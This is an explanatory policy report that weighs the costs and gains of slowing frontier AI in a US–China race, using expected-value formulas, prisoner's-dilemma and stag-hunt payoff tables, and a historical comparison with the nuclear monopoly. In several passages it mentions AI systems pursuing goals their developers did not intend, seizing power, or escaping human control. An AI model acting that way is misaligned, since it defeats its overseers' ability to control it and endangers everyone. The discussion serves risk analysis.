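# Is slowing AI worth it in a race? Decisive advantage, AI-driven science and the timing of AGI

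## What a slowdown could gain and what it could cost

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, asked his industry to improve its models more slowly, arguing that "an extra year or two" of safety work could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Three days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, told reporters there could be no moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

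Their disagreement is about frontier AI, the most capable current systems. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these systems. Safety work covers methods for making them do what their developers intend, checking that they do, and preventing misuse. Amodei thinks capabilities have begun to advance faster than this work, partly because AI systems now do a growing share of the research behind their own successors. The race argument against slowing down is that whoever does so gives a rival time to catch up or pull ahead, and the rival's lead may be permanent.

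In the same remarks, Johnson said that companies should slow down if they want to, but he ruled out a government making them do it. So a lot depends on what kind of slowdown someone means and whose it is.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Definitions vary slightly: *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that models the race as a game between two states, counts only "economically relevant" domains, while *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) counts nearly all cognitive tasks. For a race, the gap between AGI and superintelligence matters more than these variations. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state might profit from AGI by spreading it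 through its economy, whether or not it built the first one. The claim that the first builder will dominate everyone else is most plausible for superintelligence.

A lead is roughly the number of months a developer or state would need to reach what the leader can do today. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind the United States in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites the same figure for one pair of models. It also cites an estimate of nine months if American measures against Chinese developers work. Outsiders can compare only the models they can test, so the true lead could be longer or shorter, depending on what each laboratory has not released.

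A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed at which developers improve the most capable AI. A pause stops that improvement for a time. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A moratorium is a pause that a government or treaty imposes, and it may end on a condition instead of a date. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it. Pacing lets capability keep growing, but only at a rate that safety work can match. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues only for pacing and calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, disagrees in *Reacting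 to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

A slowdown is unilateral if one developer or state undertakes it alone and coordinated if its rivals join. OpenAI acted unilaterally when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). An American law that set the pace for every American laboratory would be both, since it would be coordinated among the companies but unilateral for the United States. It would address the worry about domestic competitors but not Johnson's worry about China.

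ChinaTalk notes that delaying the public release of a finished model does not slow the growth of capability inside the laboratory.

### The accounting

The gains and costs of any of these measures fit into one line:

value of a slowdown = Δp·L − d·B − Δq·H − ΔR

Each term compares the world with the slowdown to the same world without it. Δp is the fall in the probability of a catastrophe that ruins winner and loser alike, and L is the loss if one happens. The length of the delay is d, and B is the yearly value of the benefits it postpones. Δq is the rise in the chance that a rival wins the race, and H is how much worse that would be. ΔR is the change in all other risks during the delay. If the total is positive, the slowdown is worth it to the party whose gains and losses were counted. A company, a government and humanity as a whole would enter different numbers, especially for H. For example,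 which of two American companies wins may matter enormously to their shareholders but very little to anyone else.

Δp cannot exceed the risk that exists without the slowdown. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and that a full pause removes all of that risk, so a pause can gain at most 15 percentage points in their model. The second assumption favors pausing. They base the 15% on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% likelihood of disasters of this size. These are informed opinions, which nobody can check against an observed frequency.

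How far a slowdown would reduce the risk depends on what safety researchers can do with the extra time. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to show the failures that matter. Current models do show such failures, so he expects an extra year or two to help a lot. Lifland doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence, and thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small.

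L depends on what the catastrophe is and whose losses are counted. Roussel and colleagues set the value of winning safely at 1 and let the cost of losing control of a superintelligence exceed 1, since no strategic gain makes up for the collapse of civilisation. Including future generations gives a far larger L than counting only people now alive.

The delay d measures how much later a capability arrives, which can be much shorter or longer than the measure that causes it. Lifland's group modelled Amodei's proposal for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a significantly stronger new model to build the next ones. Applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. With a 14-day waiting period throughout,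 the delays would be about two and four weeks. Postponing one pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks, while other research went on, would cause a delay of only two or three days. The group stresses how uncertain these projections are, but they differ enough to show that the length of a pause is little guide to d unless one knows what stops.

B is large if Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, because a year's delay would then mean another year of avoidable deaths. It is smaller if existing models, which most slowdown proposals leave in use, could provide much of the benefit.

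H is large if the first to arrive gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all rivals, and the rival would use it badly, but small if arriving first brings only a few years of strong sales. Δq depends mainly on how long the delay is relative to the lead, and on whether the rival slows down too.

ΔR can be positive or negative. Delaying AI would prolong dangers that better AI would help to contain, such as pandemics, and this counts against slowing. But Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing towards superintelligence gives its enemies a reason to attack its data centres before the project is finished. If slowing makes war of this kind less likely, ΔR is negative, which counts in favour of slowing.

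An example with invented numbers shows how the terms trade off. All losses are measured in years of AI's benefits, so B is 1. Suppose the slowdown lasts one year, raises the chance of a rival's victory by 10 percentage points, and adds other risks equivalent to losing half a year of benefits. Suppose also that a rival's victory is a loss of 30 and a catastrophe a loss of 100. The expected losses are then 1 from the delay, 3 from the higher chance of a rival's victory, and 0.5 from the other risks. The slowdown breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.5 points, nearly a third of a 15% risk. If the rival also slows down, so that Δq is zero, 1.5 points are enough. If a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, even the unilateral slowdown breaks even with a reduction of less than half a point.

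It would be a mistake to conclude from the last figure that a large enough L settles the matter in favour of slowing. The four terms are not independent, and Δp itself can turn negative. It covers every catastrophe, whoever causes it. If a careful leader slows down and a careless rival overtakes it, the total risk may rise, and a huge L then counts just as heavily against the slowdown. (For the same reason H should contain only what is bad about a rival's *safe* victory. Otherwise the rival's accidents enter the sum twice.)

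The delay and the lead also constrain each other. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's rule that the lead of American companies over China limits how far democracies can slow down. Amodei asks for an extra year or two, which a lead of six or seven months does not cover, so by his own figures he needs a longer lead, China's cooperation, or both. He proposes to seek both. Qian asked people in Washington how long a lead would be long enough and found that nobody had a clear answer. There can be no answer until somebody estimates H and how fast Δq grows with each month of delay.

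Δq may grow more slowly than the rule suggests, because a follower has less to learn from when the leader slows. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, adopt efficiency gains that others have already proved, and read about promising techniques. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap, if they could not follow American developers closely. It concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or on their use of AI for research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. This forecast is untested, and it applies only while the rival is behind, since a rival that has drawn level no longer depends on the leader's work in this way.

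### Race or pause: two games

So far the rival has appeared only as a probability, but it is doing the same calculation, with the first party as its own Δq. In game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, an equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because whoever left would sit alone. The theory doesn't predict which shop the friends will end up in.

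Now two developers or states, A and B, each choose between racing and pausing. In each cell below, the first number is what A gets and the second is what B gets. The numbers are again invented, and higher is better.

The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to race and get 1 each, although both would prefer to pause together and get 3 each.

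In the trust dilemma, also known as the stag hunt, one payoff is different. Racing while the other side pauses now brings 2 instead of 5:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does best to match B, pausing if B pauses and racing if B races. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. Let x be the probability A assigns to B pausing. A's expected payoff is 3x from pausing and 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x from racing, so pausing is better when x is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff from racing is 1 + 4x, which is more than 3x for every x, so A does better to race however likely it thinks B is to pause.

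The confidence that A needs rises with H, the harm of losing. If A's payoff from pausing alone is −2 instead of 0, A should pause only if x is above three quarters. A state that expects subjugation if its rival wins will want to be very sure that the rival will pause too before it pauses itself. Public statements affect both sides' estimates of x. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, answered the American calls for a slowdown with "Development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Chinese officials can likewise take Johnson's remarks into account.

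Which table fits AI depends on whether winning alone is better than nobody racing. Katzke and Futerman argue that for superintelligence it is not, so states are in a trust dilemma. They start from the racers' own premise, that superintelligence would overpower the strongest militaries on earth, and reason that the winner would have to get through the race without a rival attacking first, keep control of a system that could defeat its own army too, and stop the few people who command the system from taking over at home. This is a good argument against someone who accepts the premise but ignores these dangers. Someone who acknowledges the dangers but thinks each of them is unlikely can still rank winning alone first, in which case the first table still applies.

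People often confuse the prisoner's dilemma with the trust dilemma. Connor Martin, of the Council on Foreign Relations, says in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the American companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because none of them wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't exploit it. But a company that would slow down once it trusted the others is in a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would keep racing even if the others slowed down, unless it faced a serious penalty for breaking its word. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecom analyst, describes a prisoner's dilemma in Global Times' *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Ma also said that no company would slow down, but OpenAI's September pause is a counterexample if OpenAI's account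 of it is right.

According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), the trust dilemma is easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma, because any change of payoffs that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the trust dilemma. Repeating the game is one way to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Suppose that A and B play the game in the first table repeatedly, and that B responds to a betrayal by racing in every later round. If A races from the start, it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, while restraint would give it 3 in every round. The totals are equal after two rounds, and after three A has 7 instead of 9. B's threat works only if there is a later round in which to carry it out. If the first side to reach superintelligence can dominate the other from then on, the last stretch of the race is a single round, and A has no reason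 to fear retaliation.

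## The race argument, premise by premise

In its strongest form, the race argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI can give its holder a decisive advantage.
2. If we slow down, a rival is likely to get it first.
3. The rival's victory would be worse than the danger that our speed adds.
4. No agreement would bind the rival.

If all four premises are true, we should not slow down. The argument is consistent with speed being dangerous, and some of the people who make it worry a great deal about losing control of AI. They think that losing the race is the bigger danger, and that only a unilateral slowdown is possible.

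In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could give a state a decisive military advantage. He expects it to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 soldiers. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its weapons. If AI systems improve themselves very quickly, a lead of months might be enough. His argument depends on how fast a state can turn a lead in AI into working weapons,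 which nobody has yet observed.

Aschenbrenner also thinks China can compete. In the decade before he wrote, it had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and weak security at American laboratories made their methods, and even their trained models, easy to steal. He finds a safety treaty "fanciful" because a government that fears superintelligence will also see that a lag of months could become permanent, so it will be tempted to cheat and will suspect the other side of cheating. The nuclear treaties of the 1980s were different because they left each side with thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by secretly building more. He concludes that "the United States must win".

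*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's shorter version of the race argument: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In November 2026, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). His Treasury Secretary did report an understanding with Xi Jinping that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement includes it (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

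A company can make the same argument about a careless competitor. If a careful developer slows down, people who take fewer precautions will build the most capable systems, so the careful developer has to stay at the front. Amodei combines this with the argument about states. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (the risks that AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend) and, even if they avoid those, could dominate democracies militarily. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* also begins from the claim that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead". Anthropic would profit from staying ahead whether or not the argument is sound, which is a reason to check the premises carefully.

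Bauschard complains that Amodei fears AI will escape human control and yet imagines it as an obedient tool once China has it. This seems unfair, since Amodei's warning covers both possibilities. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he asks what a country would be leading in. One country could have the best model while the other has more factories, more robots and more AI in daily use, and Amodei doesn't explain how the better model would lead to military domination.

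Another version of the argument doesn't depend on a decisive advantage. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, compare AI to the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, which had no finish line, so each side had to avoid ever falling behind. If China caught up but didn't expect to stay level, its leaders might attack Taiwan while they could. On this view, even a short pause is dangerous. But a country that falls behind in this kind of race can recover, so falling behind is far less harmful than permanent subjugation. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, adds that if nobody can reach a decisive advantage, a race for one may leave both sides in a more heavily armed version of the Cold War.

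### Is losing worse than the added danger?

Leave out the cost of delay and all other risks for the moment. A slowdown then pays if

Δp > Δq × H/L

Here Δq, like H, covers only a rival's safe victory. Suppose that slowing raises the chance of one by 20 percentage points and that it would be half as bad as a catastrophe. Slowing pays once it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 10 points. Other values give other thresholds:

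| Rise in the rival's chance of winning | H/L = 0.1 | H/L = 0.5 | H/L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.5 points | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| 20 points | 2 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| 40 points | 4 points | 20 points | 40 points |

Whether a slowdown can cut the risk by 10 points depends on how high the risk is to begin with. If racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, the slowdown has to remove two thirds of it. At 50% it has to remove only a fifth, and at 8% no slowdown could be worth it with these values. Losing AI's benefits during the delay raises the threshold. If a year without them is 1% as bad as a catastrophe, each year of delay adds one point. Doubts about the decisive advantage lower the threshold. If there is only an even chance that the winner gains one, and losing the race would otherwise do little harm, the 10 points become 5.

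Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is the better choice. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China builds one, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction. Holding back would avoid a 10% risk and accept a 20% risk of something equally bad, so the United States goes ahead. But if domination is less than half as bad as extinction, and China would keep control of its system, the United States should hold back.

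The best case for a high H is that the rival's victory would be permanent. Dictatorships have always ended eventually, but Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could remove nearly everything that has ended them. Robotic soldiers and police would obey one leader, so there could be no coup or uprising, and AI could test every citizen for disloyalty with almost perfect lie detection. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants to keep a political system that can correct its mistakes. If such a regime ruled the world for as long as humanity lasts, it might destroy most of the value of the future, and H would be close to L. Someone who expected most lives under it to be worse than no life at all would put H above L.

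A state that cares only about its own survival has another reason to treat a rival's victory and losing control of AI as equally bad, because either would end it as an independent power. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials could accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control on these grounds, much as people once used the slogan "Better dead than Red" to justify risking nuclear war.

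The best case for a low H starts from the fact that people can recover from conquest. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, said it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Katzke and Futerman, who quote him, call this position extreme, but it is extreme only if we count a single nation's losses. For humanity as a whole, a century of tyranny is a much smaller loss than extinction if a long future could follow it. So the case for a high H depends heavily on the tyranny being permanent, and that is a prediction about how well a technology that doesn't exist would protect its owner.

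H is also lower if one's own victory would be less good. Aschenbrenner hopes the American constitutional tradition would restrain the few people in command of a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman doubt it, because a race encourages speed and secrecy, which leave little room for democratic oversight. Suppose an American victory had a 20% chance of ending in permanent dictatorship and a Chinese victory an 80% chance. H would then be 60% of the harm of such a dictatorship. It would be smaller still if China left other countries alone, and Aschenbrenner admits he doesn't know what its leaders intend.

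### When the rival is careless

For two American companies, H is probably close to zero, so the argument has to rest on the rival's carelessness, which belongs in Δp. The table shows how careless the rival would have to be. It assumes that the rival has a 20% chance of arriving first if the leader races and a 40% chance if the leader slows down, and that a leader who races and arrives first has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. It varies how much slowing down reduces the leader's risk and how risky the rival is. The last column also assumes that a rival's safe victory is half as bad as a catastrophe.

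| Leader's risk after slowing | Rival's risk | Total risk if leader races | Total risk if leader slows | Cut achieved | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 20% | 11% | 9 points | 8 points |
| 5% | 40% | 24% | 19% | 5 points | 6 points |
| 15% | 40% | 24% | 25% | −1 point | 6 points |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is fairly general. Against an equally risky rival, a slowdown that makes the leader much safer is narrowly worth it. When the rival is twice as risky, the same slowdown is narrowly not worth it for a state that dreads the rival's victory, but it is still worth it for a company that only wants to avoid a catastrophe. The company should keep racing in the bottom row, where slowing makes its own system only a little safer and makes a much more dangerous rival far more likely to win. A developer that says it must stay at the front to keep AI safe is therefore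 claiming both that its competitors are much more careless than it is and that extra time would do little for its own safety. The second claim is hard to reconcile with asking for more time.

### Do the premises undermine one another?

Katzke and Futerman argue that H and the risk of catastrophe, which this report has so far treated as independent, are linked. For superintelligence to be decisive, they argue, it would have to improve very quickly, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvement or interfere with it in time. But quick improvement gives researchers little time to replace control methods that worked only on weaker systems. Anyone who argues for a large H on these grounds should therefore also accept a high risk of losing control.

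Racers can accept this and say it is why a lead matters. Aschenbrenner expects that the United States may have to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid improvement in which AI systems do the research), or move much of its computing power to safety work. It could do so with a lead of two years but not two months. He might add that a Chinese superintelligence would be just as hard to control, so American restraint alone would not remove the danger.

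This reply is better than it may sound, but it changes the conclusion. Stopping for six months is a unilateral slowdown, so Aschenbrenner is arguing for slowing down later, using a lead built up beforehand, not that slowing is never worth it. His plan also needs a much longer lead than the six or seven months that ChinaTalk estimates for late 2026, and it needs someone who will use that lead to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. OpenAI's pause in September is some evidence that a company might.

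The danger that China attacks before it loses its nuclear deterrent is harder for racers to use in their favour. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid it. China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might keep its project secret, but the data centres, power supply and chip orders would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety. Better protection against spies doesn't help, because a rival that can't catch up by stealing technology has more reason to use force. They also cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which players who were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict, although people take risks in games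 that they might not take in a real war.

*Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lets Americans test their intuitions by reversing the roles. In its scenario, China is about six months ahead in public models and rumoured to be much further ahead in secret. Congress, convinced that a Chinese superintelligence would end American independence, demands a halt and threatens a nuclear strike. The scenario makes it easy to understand why a country that is behind might threaten an attack, but it doesn't support the essay's claim that an American victory "guarantees" nuclear destruction.

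Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, list several reasons why an attack might never come. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a large project, and it is hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear power's data centres to prevent something that looks harmless. They still think a state might take the risk if it saw its rival's AI improving explosively, citing the United States' willingness to risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

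Racers can also say that the three ways round the problem don't account for time. China may be unaware now but find out in three years, when the United States could already have a lead that a limited attack would not erase. Aschenbrenner seems to expect something like this. He concedes that the incentives to strike first "will be tremendous" at the start, and proposes that once an American victory is certain, Washington should offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. But China would have to believe the promise just as it was losing the means to enforce it.

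Suppose racing adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a preventive war half as bad as a catastrophe. A slowdown would then be worth it if it cut the risk of catastrophe by 7.5 points, rather than 10. But if slowing down makes the war over Taiwan that Prasad and Welch fear 5 points more likely, and that war would be as bad as the preventive one, the two effects cancel out. Both arguments rest on the assumption that a country attacks when it sees its chances getting worse. They differ on whether China would see its chances getting worse after an American lead or an American lapse.

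### Is racing in the likely winner's interest?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that even the state most likely to win should not race, judged by its own interests alone. They define racing as putting speed ahead of everything else in AI development. They list five catastrophic risks: AI that seizes power, people who misuse obedient AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems as people increasingly rely on them. Technical work on alignment directly addresses only the first, and the winner would still face the others after its victory.

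Racing also makes technical safety work harder. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study models at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. And a test that finds a dangerous ability is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful models, both to study and to help with the research, so slowing development also slows safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is partly right. But stronger models help much less with legislation, diplomacy and institutional change, which take time however good the models are.

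They sum up the argument in payoffs, starting from a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. The added risks lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. Doubts about whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

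This is true only in the strict sense of "dominant". With the new numbers, if a state's rival holds back, the state gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing never does worse and sometimes does better, so any doubt about whether the rival will hold back is a reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to attend to the order of the payoffs, not their size, but here the order itself favours racing. However, they note that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's domination. If that pushed the value of a joint race below 0, a state should hold back even when its rival races.

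Their better argument is that a state's choice affects what its rival does. Suppose there is a 30% chance that China would hold back if the United States raced. Racing is then worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 to the United States. Restraint is worth 3 times the probability that China would hold back in response, so it is better if that probability is above about 53%. American restraint would therefore have to raise the chance of Chinese restraint by at least about 23 percentage points.

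Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider this unrealistic. In 2025 governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many developers published their models for anyone to download. They take these as signs that no race to AGI had begun. Aschenbrenner would say that a race was inevitable, since he expects China's government to join once AI's economic value becomes obvious, and that restraint until then would only have shortened the American lead. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first, but they warned that American talk of a race could persuade it to start trying.

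## What a decisive strategic advantage would require

The race argument assumes that advanced AI can give its holder a decisive strategic advantage. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines it as the point at which an actor has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025).

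To have a decisive strategic advantage, an actor must be able to dominate everyone else, even if it never uses that ability or wants to. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this may be much harder than being able to destroy them. For example, the United States and Russia can't make each other obey, even though each could destroy the other's cities.

Many claims about "winning" AI describe something weaker than a decisive strategic advantage. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, defines a first-mover advantage as an initial, time-limited lead in AI capability, deployment or infrastructure. OpenAI had one in September 2024, when it released the first model that reasons at length before answering. Military superiority is a stronger advantage, but it can still fall well short of domination. Aschenbrenner's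 example of a decisive lead is the coalition that destroyed Iraq's army in 1991, but that coalition left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years.

Sytsma himself studies what he calls a decisive economic advantage. A country has one when its lead reinforces itself, so that the income gap keeps widening and the follower has no feasible way to close it in time to matter. He leaves open whether the richer country could turn its wealth into political or military control, and it might not be able to. For example, North Korea's nuclear weapons limit what the United States can do to it, even though the American economy is hundreds of times larger.

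### From a better model to domination

A state with a lead in AI would have to do five things to dominate the others:

1. Keep better models than its rivals have.
2. Use them to invent better technology.
3. Build enough weapons or factories with that technology.
4. Become able to disarm its rivals, or to outgrow them.
5. Decide to use this ability before they catch up.

Keeping a lead in AI models is hard because rivals copy the better ones. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes several ways this happens. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Meta released its Llama models openly, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek built some of its own models on them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million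 exchanges with its models, which they could use as training material. Sometimes rivals only need to know that something works. OpenAI revealed little about how it made its first reasoning model, but DeepSeek released one four months later.

Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on industrial capacity and on manufacturing skills that nobody has fully written down. This concession matters because a state with a short lead in AI could try to use it to get ahead in something harder to copy.

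Slow manufacturing is the next obstacle. Sytsma cites estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years to build a data centre. A lead of a few months can still matter when factories take years. Suppose the leader can design a new weapon seven months before its rival, and each needs 30 months to start producing it. The leader still gets the weapon seven months earlier, but the rival has had 30 months to notice, steal the design or attack. If the rival can build the factory in 24 months, the leader's advantage shrinks to one month, so China's manufacturing strength could matter a lot.

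The attacker would also have to deal with the rival's nuclear weapons, some of which are meant to survive a first strike so that they can be used in reply. Disarming a nuclear power means destroying nearly all of them. Suppose it has 500 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. On average five survive, and the chance that none does is less than 1%. Even at 99.9% per warhead, there is a 39% chance that at least one survives. In reality the chances would not be independent, since a single undetected submarine can carry many warheads. The attacker could also try to shoot down whatever survives, or to disable the command system. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even radically advanced AI could do this to China, because many of its nuclear systems are not on any network and are hard to disrupt by cyberattack. Their argument applies more to hacking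 than to Aschenbrenner's swarms of drones, which would have to find the weapons physically.

A state's allies can also hinder its pursuit of a decisive advantage. No country can make advanced chips alone, so a state that alarmed its suppliers could lose part of its own industry. The states it threatened could also pool their resources against it.

Finally, the leader would have to be willing to attack or threaten a country that had not attacked it. Arbel and Tokson expect this to break up the leader's alliances and possibly start a nuclear war. Voters, courts and officers might refuse to support it. Forethought's essay suggests that these restraints could fail if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy.

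If a state had an 80% chance of managing each of the five steps, given that it had managed the earlier ones, it would have a 33% chance of managing all five. The chances could be much higher with a superintelligence, since a system that can design a working missile defence can probably also help organise the factories. Still, anyone who claims that a lead in AI is decisive is claiming that the state would manage all five steps, and usually argues for only one or two.

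The same obstacles would protect the United States if it slowed down and China went ahead. To dominate, China would have to disarm or outgrow a nuclear power that, together with its allies, produces more than half of the world's output. Someone who thinks an American lead could never become domination should therefore not be very afraid of a Chinese one, unless they think China would face much weaker restraints at home.

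### The nuclear monopoly and the conquest of the Americas

From the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, but it did not dominate the world. In those years the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. In 1946, it had fewer than a dozen of the uranium and plutonium cores needed to make them, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). By 1949 it had a plan to strike 70 Soviet target areas in about 30 days, and a committee of officers estimated the effects. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues assumed that every bomb would reach its target. They expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. Even so, they concluded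 that the attack alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender and would increase most Soviet people's will to fight. They also concluded that the Soviet army could still advance rapidly into parts of western Europe.

The committee still considered early use of the bomb a very great advantage, and fuel shortages would have weakened the Soviet army as the war went on. So it was describing a weapon that would help the United States win a long war, which is military superiority in the sense above.

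In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant suggests that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year of its nuclear monopoly and quickly building more bombs. Another replies that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that the bombers might not have got through. The Harmon committee's findings favour the second view, since the committee assumed a much larger attack than the United States could have made in 1945. A third participant argues that a government with an even chance of ruling the world and an even chance of being destroyed would probably not take the gamble. If that is right, the monopoly would not have led to world domination even with more bombs.

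The Americans also didn't know how much time they had. In a lecture at the Carnegie Council (2010), the historian Michael Gordin describes predictions for a Soviet bomb that ranged from two years to never. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, settled on 20 years, partly because he had secretly secured 97% of the world's known uranium, which he could not tell the people he was trying to convince. Physicists who knew their Soviet colleagues' work tended to predict about five years. Uranium was the bottleneck of the Soviet project, but it delayed the project by far less than 20 years. A government that believed Groves and planned to use its lead for safety work would have expected that lead to last until the mid-1960s.

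The Soviet scientists got a great deal of help from the Americans. Hiroshima showed them that a bomb was possible, which the Americans had not known when they began. Six days later the US government published an official history of the project, and the Soviets translated it and distributed it widely. Spies supplied about 1,000 more pages. According to Gordin, the most important thing in those pages was that a plutonium bomb needs an implosion design, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. The spies supplied the basic idea, but the Soviets had to work out the details.

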